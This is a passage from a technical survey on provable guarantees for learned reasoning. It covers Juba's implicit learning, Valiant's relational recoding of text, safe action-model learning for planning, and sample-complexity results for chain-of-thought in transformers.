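The amount of common-sense knowledge was another motive. Juba and Li (2015), in *Lecture 18*, estimate it at 10 million to 100 million pieces. Cyc, a project that has tried to write common sense down since the 1980s, had about 7 million assertions at the time and was far from complete.

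The theory uses what Juba and others call PAC semantics, a weaker notion of truth that Valiant introduced with Robust Logic. A statement is (1 − ε)-valid if it is true in at least a fraction 1 − ε of scenes from the source. Implicit learning handles examples that show some facts and hide others. If the examples showed every fact, the system could check a statement by counting how often it is true, and if they showed none, it would have only ordinary logic to use. Which facts are hidden may depend on the facts themselves, as when people with very high incomes decline to state them in a survey.

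A rule is p-testable if at least a fraction p of the partial examples contain enough visible facts to show that the rule is true. For example, if 99 percent of bird records include the fact that the bird flies, "birds fly" is 0.99-testable, whatever else the records omit.

The method also needs proofs that stay valid when the system fills in known values. Chaining has this property. If A is known to be true, a rule that requires A and B becomes one that requires only B. If A is known to be false, the rule can't fire, so the system can drop it. In both cases, what remains is still a valid chain. Juba shows that several standard proof systems have the same property.

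For each partial example, the algorithm fills in the visible facts in both the question and the background rules, then searches for a proof. It returns p̂, the share of examples for which it found one.

Juba illustrates this with the aviary. A visitor knows that the birds there fly unless they are penguins, and that penguins eat fish. At feeding time, the visitor sees which birds eat fish but doesn't directly observe which are penguins or can fly. If a bird doesn't eat fish, the visitor can infer from the second rule that it is not a penguin, and then from the first that it flies. If a bird eats fish, there is no proof that it flies. The algorithm therefore counts the birds that don't eat fish, without having to state the imperfect rule that birds in this aviary don't eat fish.

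### The theorem and its sample size

Juba and Chakraborty (2015), in *Lecture 19*, state the guarantee for

m = (1/(2γ²)) ln(2/δ)

independent partial examples, where γ is the margin of error and δ the probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, two things hold. The statement "if the background rules are true, so is the answer" is (p̂ − γ)-valid, which is a form of soundness. There is also a limited form of completeness. Suppose that some unstated rules would complete a proof of the answer, and that the visible facts confirm all of them together in at least a share p + γ of examples. Then p̂ is at least p.

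For γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 1/(2γ²) is 200 and ln(200) is about 5.30, so m is about 1,060. If 954 of 1,060 birds don't eat fish, p̂ is 0.90, and the visitor can be 99 percent confident that at least 85 percent of the birds fly. This assumes that the two background rules have no exceptions. If each of them fails for 2 percent of birds, the additive bound lowers the figure to 81 percent.

Soundness follows because a proof that uses only the visible facts and the background rules is correct whatever the hidden facts are. The share of successful proofs therefore can't exceed the share of sampled scenes in which the background rules imply the answer. Completeness follows because a rule that the visible facts confirm simplifies to "true" and drops out of the proof. When this happens to all the unstated rules at once, the remaining proof needs only the background rules, and the algorithm finds it.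 In both cases, a share of the sample estimates the true share. The probability that the estimate is off by more than γ in the harmful direction is at most e^(−2mγ²), and setting this bound equal to δ/2 gives the formula for m.

Unlike the PAC bound, the formula has no ln N term, because the algorithm never chooses a rule from a list of candidates. But m must increase with the number of questions. For a million questions fixed in advance, with a total failure probability of 1 percent, m rises from 1,060 to about 3,820.

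Implicit learning also reduces the number of examples needed for long chains. A chain of one hundred explicitly learned rules needed about 1.4 million examples for 95 percent accuracy. With implicit learning and γ = 0.025, about 4,240 examples are enough to certify an answer at 95 percent, whatever the chain's length, if the algorithm finds a proof in at least 97.5 percent of the examples. The algorithm measures how often the visible facts confirm all the unstated rules together, so it accounts for overlap between errors, which the additive bound ignores.

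The 4,240 examples yield only one number for one question, while the 1.4 million yield rules that a system can apply to new scenes and questions. The unstated rules must also be about visible facts. Nobody in the aviary recorded which birds fly, so the algorithm could not have learned the link between penguins and flight from the data, and the visitor had to supply it.

### The price of searching for proofs

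Implicit learning avoids the hard problem of finding a rule, but it still has to search for a proof in every example. For unrestricted logic, that search can take exponential time. Juba therefore restricts the proofs allowed in systems such as resolution, which combines "A or x" with "B or not x" to conclude "A or B". If a proof can keep only s statements in memory at a time and must derive a statement again whenever it reuses it, the running time for each example grows with n^(2(s−1)), where n is the number of facts. With 100 facts, this factor is 10,000 for s = 2, 100 million for s = 3 and a trillion for s = 4. The completeness guarantee covers only answers that have a proof within the chosen limit.

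The definition of testability is also stricter than one might want. It would be more natural to count a rule as confirmed whenever it is true for every possible value of the hidden facts. But Juba shows that checking this can be NP-complete, and so presumably infeasible, and that any workable alternative must come with a feasible way to check it.

Another drawback is that nobody can inspect the rules. In *Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning*, Juba (2019) acknowledges that the earlier method yields only separate proofs for individual examples, which may not be enough for human oversight. The 2019 algorithm works backward from the question, checking each statement it would need to prove against the data. If the data support a statement, the algorithm adds it to the list of rules and stops searching there. The result is an explicit proof with explicit premises. A bank could screen for fraud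 by using the algorithm to find which visible properties of a transaction history guarantee that it is legitimate, then flagging future transactions that lack them.

Hidden exceptions are a problem here too, because the algorithm accepts a rule unless it sees enough counterexamples to reject it. The guarantee again depends on η, the probability that a counterexample is visible when the rule fails. Juba analyzes a simple case in which a coin toss decides whether to hide each fact. A rule that mentions k facts then has an η of at least 1/2^k. For ten facts, this bound is about one in a thousand, so the learner may need a thousand times as many examples as it would with complete data.

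### Infinitely many objects

Juba's first theorem covers a fixed, finite list of facts. *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic* (Belle and Juba, 2019) extends it to rules about all objects in an infinite domain. One of the paper's examples has two background rules: everyone other than Logan is a mutant, and any teammate of a mutant is a mutant. The data list some teammates but never mention mutants. If an example shows that Scott is Logan's teammate, then Scott is a mutant by the first rule, so Logan is one by the second, a conclusion that follows from neither the rules nor the data alone. The proof works the same way if another example mentions Ororo instead of Scott.

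The algorithm needs only finitely many checks, even when the domain is infinite. The background rules apply in the same way to every object they don't name, so a few of those objects can represent the rest. The algorithm needs only the names that occur in the question and the background rules, plus as many extra names as the largest number of variables in any rule. The sample size is the same as before, about 1,060 for γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, and doesn't depend on the number of rules or relations. To keep the running time polynomial, Belle and Juba limit how many times a proof may split into cases.

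The question must be about named individuals, such as whether Logan is a mutant. A finite example can't confirm a claim about infinitely many objects, so Belle and Juba expected general questions to need a different framework with stronger assumptions. They suggested one in which false rules often produce a visible counterexample, and Ge and Juba's 2026 algorithm relies on an assumption of this kind. *Learning Implicitly with Noisy Data in Linear Arithmetic* (2020) extends implicit learning to statements about numbers.

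### Valiant's recoding of text

Implicit learning needs a logical proof search for every question, which fits poorly with how language models work. Valiant's May 2026 scheme for tagging relations in text, the Unary Relational Integracode, is meant for standard networks. "Unary" means that each added token describes a single object. "Integracode" comes from the Latin for "whole", because the code gathers a text's information about an object in one place.

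Before training, a program called a semantic analyzer finds relations within sentences, and a discourse analyzer finds relations between them. The recoding then splits each relation into one token for each of its places. "Insulted" becomes Insulted¹, which marks the person who insults, and Insulted², which marks the person insulted. Every original token gets a block of h tokens, of which the first is the original and the other h − 1 are available for such marks. If Bob insulted Joe and Sue likes Joe, the blocks contain:

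| Original token | Added tokens |
|---|---|
| Bob | Insulted¹ |
| Joe | Insulted², Likes² |
| Sue | Likes¹ |

If a training text also reports that Sue took revenge on Bob, Sue's block contains Revenges¹ and Bob's contains Revenges². The network learns to predict these two tokens in texts that don't mention the revenge.

In this format, the condition of the revenge rule is that one block contains Insulted¹, another contains both Insulted² and Likes², and a third contains Likes¹. These four requirements are joined by "and" into one term. The three people may be anywhere in the text, so the full rule uses "or" to join one such term for each possible choice of positions. The result is a 4-DNF formula, which the elimination method can learn.

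Proposition 1 generalizes this to rules whose left-hand side consists of one or more alternatives joined by "or", each of which is a set of relations joined by "and", possibly with phrases such as "there is a y". The relations in each alternative have a total number of places, and k is the largest of these totals. The revenge rule has two relations with two places each, so k is 4. According to the proposition, every such rule has a corresponding k-DNF in the new format, which correctly predicts the rule's right-hand side in every scene where no relation occurs more than once.

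Two rules applied in sequence also correspond to a single k-DNF, usually with a larger k. In Valiant's example, one rule derives a two-place relation D from relations that have four places in total, and a second rule uses D and a one-place relation. Replacing D with its definition gives a 5-DNF.

The format is compact because it turns a text of N tokens into only hN tokens, whereas the general encoding in Robust Logic creates up to N^r yes-or-no variables for a relation with r places. For N = 100,000, h = 10 and r = 2, that is a million tokens against ten billion variables. A token carries more information than a yes-or-no variable, but the number of tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the number of variables in this example grows with its square. The older encoding was adequate for the small scenes in Robust Logic, but it is impractical for the long texts that language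 models process.

A shorter encoding doesn't necessarily reduce the computation. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, one part of the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, so ten times as many tokens require a hundred times as many steps in that part. Valiant hopes that the explicit relations will allow simpler networks whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. With ten times as many tokens and internal representations ten times as large, such a network would take 100dN steps, where d is the original representation size and N is the original number of tokens. A transformer would take dN² + d²N. For d = 5,000 and N = 100,000, the simpler network would need about a thousandth as many steps, not counting those used by the analyzers. But no one has shown that such a network could learn the relations.

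The new network would also output relation tokens along with words. A language model runs its network again for each new token, and Valiant argues that current models lose any relations they worked out internally in the previous run. With the new format, a model could output the relation that Sue took revenge on Bob and use it in the next run, much as Robust Logic adds a fact to a scene. Valiant also suggests, more speculatively, that successive layers of one network might apply several rules in a single run.

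### Limits of the recoding

The compactness comes from discarding information. Suppose the text also says that Joan likes Bill. Joan's block then contains Likes¹, just as Sue's does, and the code doesn't record who likes whom. The formula finds that Bob insulted Joe, that Joan likes somebody, and that somebody likes Joe, so it predicts that Joan will take revenge on Bob as well. If ten people each like a different one of ten others, the code allows a hundred pairings, of which only ten are real. The output is ambiguous in the same way. If two people take revenge on two others, the tokens don't show who took revenge on whom.

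Valiant replies that the network would learn some function that has passed tests on real recoded text, rather than this exact formula, and that such a function would not have the problem. This reply replaces the proof with testing. A system could also detect passages with repeated relations and decline to make relational predictions there, but it would then give up completeness wherever relations repeat, which may happen often in ordinary prose.

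The scheme also depends on the analyzers. If a story calls Joe "he" in one sentence and "my brother" in another, the discourse analyzer has to recognize that both mean Joe and put Insulted² and Likes² together in at least one block. If it fails, the rule does not fire, even if the network has learned it perfectly. Proposition 1 takes the recoded text as given, so these errors are in addition to any it covers. Valiant lists how accurate the analyzers must be as an open question.

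Learning a k-DNF can also take a very long time, because the best known methods take time exponential in k in the worst case. The formula may need a term for each of about N^k combinations of positions, which is 10^20 for N = 100,000 and k = 4. Valiant expects real text to be easier because related words tend to occur close together. If they are never more than 100 tokens apart, the number of combinations falls to around 100 million. For comparison, Valiant cites evidence that deep networks learn parity, the task of telling whether an unknown set of k inputs contains an odd or even number of ones, about as well as theory allows for methods of their kind. This still takes them time exponential in k.

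Exceptions are a further difficulty, which Valiant's paper does not resolve. The classic result that k-DNF rules are learnable assumes that some k-DNF fits the data perfectly, and few rules about revenge fit perfectly. The best guarantee for noisy k-DNF learning that Juba cited in 2016 multiplies the error of the best rule by about n^(k/3), where n is the number of properties. With 1,000 properties and k = 4, the factor is 10,000, so if the best rule fails once in a million cases, the learned rule is guaranteed to be only about 99 percent accurate. A network might do much better in practice, but Proposition 1 gives no reason to expect it.

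Valiant calls the recoding a heuristic. He reports no experiments with it and cites only a small 2008 study of missing-word prediction, which used Robust Logic with a different encoding. The May paper leaves some questions to experiment, including which relations the analyzers should mark and whether the rules in natural language are easier to learn than the worst case.

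## Theorems: learned action models and safe plans

The rules in Robust Logic predict one fact about a situation from other facts. A robot, or a program that plans medical treatment, also needs rules about what its actions do. These rules form an action model, which lists each action's preconditions (the facts that must hold for the action to work) and effects (the facts that the action makes true or false). Unlocking a door, for example, requires a key and leaves the door unlocked. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Planning is a form of chaining, because the effects of one action provide preconditions for later ones. Programs called planners can find plans given an action model, but writing the model by hand is difficult.

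In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) asked how to learn an action model when a failed plan is unacceptable. Their example is a team of tiny robots that deliver a drug inside a human body and probably can't replan after a mistake. The learner can't experiment either, so it has only recordings of plans that succeeded, perhaps with a human operator in control. Soundness means that every plan that is valid according to the learned model also works in the real world. Stern and Juba derive soundness from safety, a condition on single actions. A learned model is safe if, whenever it permits an action in some state, the action works there and produces exactly the state that the model predicts.

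### Learning from successes alone

Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, call the method SAM (Safe Action Model) learning. It starts with the most restrictive model possible, in which no action has any effects and every action requires every fact and its opposite, so none is permitted. For each successful action in the recordings, it then deletes any preconditions that were not true just beforehand and adds whatever became true to the action's effects.

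Suppose that a robot's recordings track five facts: whether the robot holds the key, whether the door is locked, whether the hall lamp is on, whether it is raining, and whether the robot is carrying a box. In reality, unlocking the door requires only the key, and it has two effects, because a sensor also turns on the lamp. The algorithm knows none of this and sees three successes:

| | State before unlocking | What changed | Preconditions kept so far | Effects found so far |
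|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | key, locked, lamp on, dry, no box | door unlocked | key, locked, lamp on, dry, no box | door unlocked |
| 2 | key, locked, lamp on, raining, no box | door unlocked | key, locked, lamp on, no box | door unlocked |
| 3 | key, locked, lamp off, dry, no box | door unlocked, lamp on | key, locked, no box | door unlocked, lamp on |

The final model wrongly lists not carrying a box as a precondition for unlocking the door. One recorded success with a box would remove this precondition. The key stays on the list however many successes are recorded, because unlocking never succeeds without it. In general, a real precondition holds at every success, so the algorithm never deletes it.

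The lamp example shows why missing effects do no harm. After two observations, the model doesn't include the fact that unlocking turns on the lamp. But it permits unlocking only when the lamp is already on, so the missing effect changes nothing. The observation that removes this precondition, the third, also reveals the effect. Juba and colleagues prove that whenever an effect is missing from the model, the fact it would make true was already true before every recorded success, so that fact is still a precondition.

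The learned model can therefore be wrong only by ruling out actions that would have worked. In Robust Logic, the rules' error bounds add up over a long chain. With a safe action model, the state after each permitted action is exactly the predicted one, so a hundred-step plan is as safe as a one-step plan. The proof makes no assumption about where the new problem comes from. Distribution shift can leave the model useless because it permits no plan for the new problems, but it can't make a permitted plan fail as long as the actions still work as they did in the recordings.

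Some of this caution is unavoidable. The three observations are consistent with a robot that needs a free hand to turn the key, and that robot would fail to unlock the door while holding a box. Juba and colleagues prove that no other safe model consistent with the same recordings permits more than theirs.

Most methods for learning action models look only for a model that is consistent with the recordings, which is a much weaker requirement than safety. For example, a model with the correct effects and no preconditions is consistent with every successful plan, but it would let the robot unlock the door without a key. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) describes the models that fit the data as a range from cautious to optimistic. Models at the cautious end are sound, and those at the optimistic end are complete. Complete models are useful for checking whether a plan might exist,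 and they can also learn from failed attempts.

A planner with a safe model sometimes finds no plan for a problem that has one. Stern and Juba use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely a problem is to be solvable when the planner finds no plan. Suppose that 90 percent of problems have a solution and the planner misses 5 percent of those. It returns no plan for 14.5 percent of all problems, and nearly a third of these have a solution. Failure to find a plan is therefore weak evidence that the task is impossible. Any plan the planner does find is certain to work if the theorem's assumptions hold.

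### How many recordings the learner needs

The PAC bound returns at this point, but it now limits how often the planner finds nothing. In the door example, each of the five facts can be a positive precondition, a negative one or neither, and the same three options exist for effects. That makes 3^10, or 59,049, possible models. With L for the number of facts that each model has to settle, here five, the bound of Juba and colleagues is

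m ≥ (1/ε)(2L ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

If ε and δ are both 5 percent, this gives 280 recordings. With 95 percent confidence, a model learned from that many recordings permits a plan for at least 95 percent of new solvable problems from the same source.

The 2017 method learned a separate rule for each combination of objects, so a model learned from a world of eight blocks could not be used with nine. The 2021 method learns one rule for loading any package onto any truck. L is then the number of ways an action's participants can fill the places in a fact. In the paper's example of a truck that moves, loads and unloads, L is 6, and the bound is 324 recordings regardless of the number of trucks, packages and places.

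In simulations, SAM learning needed far fewer recorded plans. Juba and colleagues tested it on twelve standard domains from planning competitions. It recovered the real action model from a single plan in eleven of them and from two plans in the other, a parking puzzle. FAMA, an earlier algorithm without a safety guarantee, also recovered every model but often needed more data. In the largest version of a floor-painting task, it used 52 recorded actions, compared with 16 for SAM learning. These domains suit SAM learning because their actions are deterministic, the recordings show every fact, and each participant in an action is a different object. If the same object can fill two roles in an action, it may be unclear which role an observed effect belongs to. The extended algorithm in the same paper forbids the action wherever the answer would matter.

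### Numbers, exceptions and hidden facts

Real actions often depend on quantities. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) handles these by permitting an action only within the convex hull of the values at which it has succeeded, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. Suppose a manager can move a worker away from any farm with at least one worker, and the recordings show moves from farms with 1, 2 and 11 workers. If this is the only number that varies, the model permits the move for any number from 1 to 11 but not for 12. This is safe if the real preconditions are linear inequalities joined by "and", because the values that satisfy them also form a convex shape, which must contain the hull.

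Completeness is harder to guarantee with numeric quantities. Even for a condition as simple as x ≤ y, no safe learner is guaranteed to solve most new problems after any fixed number of recordings. The first version of the algorithm also permitted no action until the recordings contained n + 1 independent combinations of values for n quantities. The improved version permits an action after one success, though at first only in states with the same values. The safety proof assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding errors can invalidate it.

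Some effects occur only under certain conditions. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. Data from patients with common blood types can't reveal this reaction. The paper's algorithm therefore keeps a list of every condition that might trigger each possible effect, and removes a condition when it held and the effect did not follow. As long as no recorded patient has had a reaction, the learned model permits the medicine only for patients who meet none of the remaining conditions. The rare blood type is still on the list, so patients who have it don't get the medicine.

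This protection requires a lot of data, because the list includes combinations of facts. For a domain with 20 facts and 5 actions, with ε and δ of 5 percent, the paper's bound is about 304,000 recordings if one fact can trigger an effect, 8.2 million if it may take two facts together, and 132 million if it may take three. Mordoch and colleagues prove that any safe learner faces this exponential growth. In practice, the algorithm needed only a few recordings to learn a model equivalent to the real one in most of the six benchmark domains they tried.

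Recordings may also leave facts out. Le, Juba and Stern (2024), in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability*, point out that if some fact is always hidden, the learner can never rule it out as a precondition, so a safe model can't permit any action. Like Ge and Juba, they therefore assume bounded concealment, but here η is the minimum probability that, when an action succeeds without a fact, the recording shows that fact's value both before and after the action. The simpler of their two algorithms again needs 1/η times as many recordings. If a coin toss decides whether each fact is visible in each state, η is 1/4, and the door example needs about 1,120 recordings instead of 280.

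Actions with random outcomes have been the hardest to include. Deng and Juba (2026), in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, prove a version for actions that have a small number of possible outcomes, each of which may change many facts at once. The learned model permits an action only in states where its account of the outcomes is accurate. A permitted plan can still fail by chance, but the planner knows approximately how likely that is. Juba and colleagues expected that if the recordings were noisy, safety could at best hold with high probability, and that it would be unattainable if the world were also random and the facts had different, unknown error rates.

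### Which symbols a robot needs

All these theorems start from a list of facts that somebody has chosen. A robot with a camera has only images and a set of skills, such as grasping and placing, so someone or something must decide which facts to track. In 2018, George Konidaris and colleagues proposed that the skills determine the symbols, and *STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) starts from this idea. Two physical situations count as the same if the same skills work in both, lead to equivalent results and satisfy the same goals.

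To check a plan of two skills, one has to know whether the first skill works in the starting situation and whether the second works in every situation the first can lead to. Symbols for two kinds of sets, the situations where a skill works and the situations it can produce, are therefore enough to check a plan of any length, one step at a time. They are also necessary in the sense that, without symbols that distinguish the situations where grasping works from those where it fails, the check will be wrong for some plan. Other features, such as the color of the wall, need no symbol unless a skill or a goal depends on them.

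This specifies what the symbols must accomplish, but a robot still has to find them from limited data. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) uses a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, to propose symbols in words and to judge from images whether each one holds. The paper works out conditions under which a learned model supports sound and complete planning, and uses them to derive a rule for when the robot needs a new symbol. Suppose one attempt at a skill succeeds and another fails. The robot needs a new symbol if its current model predicts success for both attempts, or if both produce the same change in the existing symbols. For example, if two attempts to stack one block on another look identical in the existing symbols but only one works, the system shows the foundation model both attempts and prompts it for a property that distinguishes them.

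SkillWrapper thus learns from failures as well as successes, and it deliberately tries sequences of skills that it predicts will fail. This is reasonable for stacking blocks but impossible for robots inside a patient. The running system also meets the conditions only approximately, because the foundation model may propose a poor symbol or misread an image. Yang and colleagues handle such errors empirically, keeping a symbol if it explains enough of the data and discarding small groups of unusual effects as noise. This makes the system more robust, but it could also discard a rare, real effect like the allergic reaction. In simulation and on real robots, the learned symbols let planners combine skills to solve long tasks that were new to the robots.

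STRIPS-WM learns an action model from images without using a foundation model. Each training example contains an image, a number identifying an action, and the image after that action, with no information about objects or what the action means. A neural network first assigns each image to one of a finite number of abstract states, which gives a graph whose arrows are the recorded actions. A solver then looks for yes-or-no symbols, and for preconditions and effects expressed in those symbols, that explain the graph. Finally, another network learns to read the symbols from new images, so that a planner can find actions leading from the state in a starting image to the state in a goal image.

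Ajith and Chamzas prove that every solution the solver returns in the middle step is a well-formed action model. They also prove that if the solver makes no exceptions for recorded arrows, the model reproduces all of them exactly. If the solver makes no exceptions of any kind, they prove that its solutions correspond exactly to the action models of the chosen size that fit the graph and meet the other stated constraints.

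All of these guarantees are relative to the learned graph, which may not match the world. If the first network assigns images of a locked and an unlocked door to the same abstract state, the solver may perfectly explain a graph that omits the lock. The data must also cover the states and transitions that the robot will need. When no recording shows an action in some state, the method provisionally assumes that the action is impossible there, although perhaps nobody tried it. Among models that explain the graph equally well, the solver selects those with the fewest effects and then the fewest preconditions, so a model from STRIPS-WM may permit an action in a state where no recording supports it. SAM learning instead keeps every precondition that the data allow, which makes its plans safe.

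The method still planned better from images than the alternatives Ajith and Chamzas tested on rearranging objects, which included LatPlan, an earlier system that also learns symbols from pictures, and predicting future images. They also ran tests with a simulated robot arm, deliberately disturbing perception and movement. In these tests, errors in grasping and placing objects did add up over the steps, which limited success on longer plans. The theorems don't cover grasping and placing.

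### Verifiable world models and what they omit

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes a research agenda for making formal checking part of learning in open environments. The paper's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. The robot's designers would write a formal requirement that it eventually deliver the package and always avoid collisions, and they would derive its training reward from that requirement. While the robot learns a model of the warehouse, a verifier would check the model against the requirement and reject risky changes in behavior. The robot would also keep estimating how much its model differs from the real warehouse. If somebody blocks a corridor, a language model would write a revised model as a program, and the verifier would check it before the robot relied on it. A foundation world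 model would be a lasting, reusable store of such checked components.

Some parts of this exist already. In safe policy improvement, a method that Delgrange wants to extend, a robot adopts new behavior only if it is an improvement under every model plausible given the data. SAM learning likewise permits an action only where it works under every action model that fits the recordings. But existing versions of safe policy improvement need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments. Delgrange also warns that programs written by language models may be inconsistent, that verification may be too slow for repeated revisions, and that errors could grow as the model or the stated requirement drifts.

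A more basic objection is that a proof about a model doesn't cover what the model omits. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that shields, which are programs that block a robot's unsafe actions, can guarantee safety only if they have a valid simplified description of how the world behaves. Such a description is hard to get when a robot handles objects by touch. Delgrange's own example is a shortcut through the warehouse that the robot has rarely used. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there, and the robot has never seen one. The proposed remedy is to measure how well the data cover each part of the warehouse and to mark the shortcut as uncertified.

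That works if the omission shows up as a lack of data. Suppose instead that the robot has used the shortcut a thousand times, always at night, and the forklifts run during the day. If the model has no variable for the time of day, a coverage measure based on the model's variables would count the shortcut as thoroughly explored.

The results on action models make the difference precise. If blood type is on the list of facts but always hidden, a safe learner does not permit giving the flu medicine to anyone. Patients go without the medicine, but the problem is impossible to overlook. If blood type is not on the list at all, and no patient in the recordings had a reaction, the learner permits the medicine even for patients with the rare blood type. The proof of safety is still valid, but one of its assumptions is false, because the recorded facts no longer determine what the medicine does. Nothing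 in the recordings would reveal this. Under the theorem's assumptions a permitted plan never fails, so the first reaction would show that at least one assumption is wrong.

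## Theorems: reasoning in text by neural networks

The guarantees of Robust Logic and safe action models depend on explicit rules, whose errors can be counted one by one in a proof. A language model that reasons in text has no such list of rules, and Valiant knew of no comparable soundness argument for it. Theorists have nevertheless proved several results about networks that write out their reasoning. The best-known argument about such networks concludes that long chains of text must fail, but it is not one of these proved results.

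### The compounding-error argument

Suppose a language model gets each step of an argument right 99 percent of the time. Its chance of getting 100 steps right in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, and for 1,000 steps about 0.004 percent. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has used this calculation to argue that language models are doomed. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slides gave the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as (1 − e)^n, where e is the error rate per token, "assuming independence of errors". The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion assumes that errors are independent, that the model never corrects one, and that every step matters.

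If errors at different steps aren't assumed to be independent, 99 percent accuracy at each of 100 steps is compatible with any overall success rate from 0 to 99 percent, as with chained rules. The additive bound uses only the lower end of that range. LeCun's argument requires an upper limit on the chain's success rate, and the error rate per step alone gives none below 99 percent.

Another version of the argument does not assume independence. As *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* recounts it, each token that a model samples takes it slightly further from the human text in its training data, so its predictions get worse as it goes on. This is the kind of distribution shift that Michael found in chained rules, and it is possible but not inevitable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyzes systems that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions, much as a language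 model learns by copying text. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and is one of N candidates. After training on n recorded runs, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance (a standard measure of difference) between the learner's complete runs and the expert's is at most 2 ln(N/δ)/n, which does not explicitly depend on the length of a run.

The premise about correction matters most for models that check their work. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and treats the independence and unrecoverability of errors in such systems as an empirical question. Formal versions of the argument need similar assumptions. The proofs in *Faith and Fate* (2023) use stylized examples and cap the probability of recovering from a mistake. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language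 Models* (2026) rules out correction by assuming that further text never brings a wrong output closer to the right one.

A small change to the example shows how much depends on this. Suppose the model still goes wrong 1 percent of the time at each step, but once it has gone wrong, it has a 10 percent chance at each later step of noticing and repairing the mistake. It is then on the right track about 91 percent of the time after both 100 and 1,000 steps. Experiments are needed to show whether real models notice their own mistakes that often.

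Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the premise that every step matters. They cite a measurement that only about 9 percent of the tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and argue that an answer's correctness depends on these key tokens. If key tokens remain a fixed share of the text, accuracy still declines exponentially with length, but more slowly. For example, if 9 percent of tokens are key and each has a 1 percent error rate, a text of 1,000 tokens is correct about 40 percent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about 0.01 percent. Accuracy avoids exponential decline only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, perhaps leveling off once the main decisions are made. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this slower growth as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model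 on one benchmark.

### What written steps let a transformer compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it produces a token. Writing intermediate steps removes this limit, because the network can read its own earlier output and continue from it. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much computational power these steps add, depending on how fast their number grows with the input length n.

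A transformer that writes no intermediate steps can't solve some simple sequential problems for inputs of every length, such as deciding whether a path of arrows leads from one point of a network to another. Allowing a number of steps proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, adds little power, and the transformer still can't solve the path problem. Both of these negative results rest on standard conjectures about computation. With a number of steps proportional to n, a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In the proof, a transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step of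 the machine.

One problem that becomes solvable is Horn-clause satisfiability, which amounts to chaining rules of the form "if A and B, then C" until they produce a contradiction or nothing new. In principle, a transformer that writes out its steps can therefore chain explicit rules without error. The construction assumes an idealized transformer, with attention that divides equally among the tokens it selects, a slightly modified normalization step, and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), later work showed that written steps also let transformers with finite precision and a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems. All these results establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

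### Learning to write correct chains

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) address the training question with a simple model in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. A generator is a function that takes a text and returns the next token. To answer a prompt, it adds T tokens one at a time, as a language model does, and the last token is the answer. The learner has a set of candidate generators and must imitate the one that produced the examples.

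Because a generator and a prompt together determine the whole chain, N candidate generators offer at most N ways of answering, however long the chains are. The PAC sample bound therefore applies with one complete chain as one example. For 2^1000 candidates, about 14,000 chains are enough for 95 percent accuracy with 99 percent confidence, whether each chain has ten steps or ten thousand. (Joshi and colleagues state the bound with an extra factor of 2.)

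By contrast, a hundred separately learned rules in Robust Logic needed about 1.4 million examples for the same accuracy. Using the same generator at every step reduces the number of examples needed. If each of a hundred steps had its own generator, there would be 2^100,000 possible combinations, and the bound would again be about 1.4 million.

Networks with real-valued weights form an infinite class, so counting candidates no longer works. Theorists instead use the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs on which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no outputs. Joshi and colleagues prove that a learner may need a number of examples proportional to d·T if it sees only prompts and final answers, but that a number proportional to d·log T is enough if it sees the whole chains. Learning from whole chains is also computationally feasible whenever finding a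 generator that fits given next tokens is feasible, but learning from answers alone may still be infeasible.

Three papers from 2026 remove the remaining dependence on length. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) does so at the price of a constant that can be much larger than d. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, then proved that for yes-or-no tokens a number of examples proportional to

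(d + ln(1/δ))/ε

is enough, even though a single wrong token makes a chain count as wrong. For larger vocabularies, a related measure replaces d. Nobody can improve on this rate in general, because learning to predict just one token already requires it.

However, Li's method is impractical because for every new prompt it must build a graph of all the chains the candidates could write for that prompt and the training prompts. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reach the same rate for yes-or-no tokens with a much simpler method. They train several generators on random resamples of the examples, require each to reproduce every chain in its resample, and choose each new token by majority vote. With δ at 1 percent, 18 generators are enough for chains of 1,000 tokens, and 28 for chains of a million.

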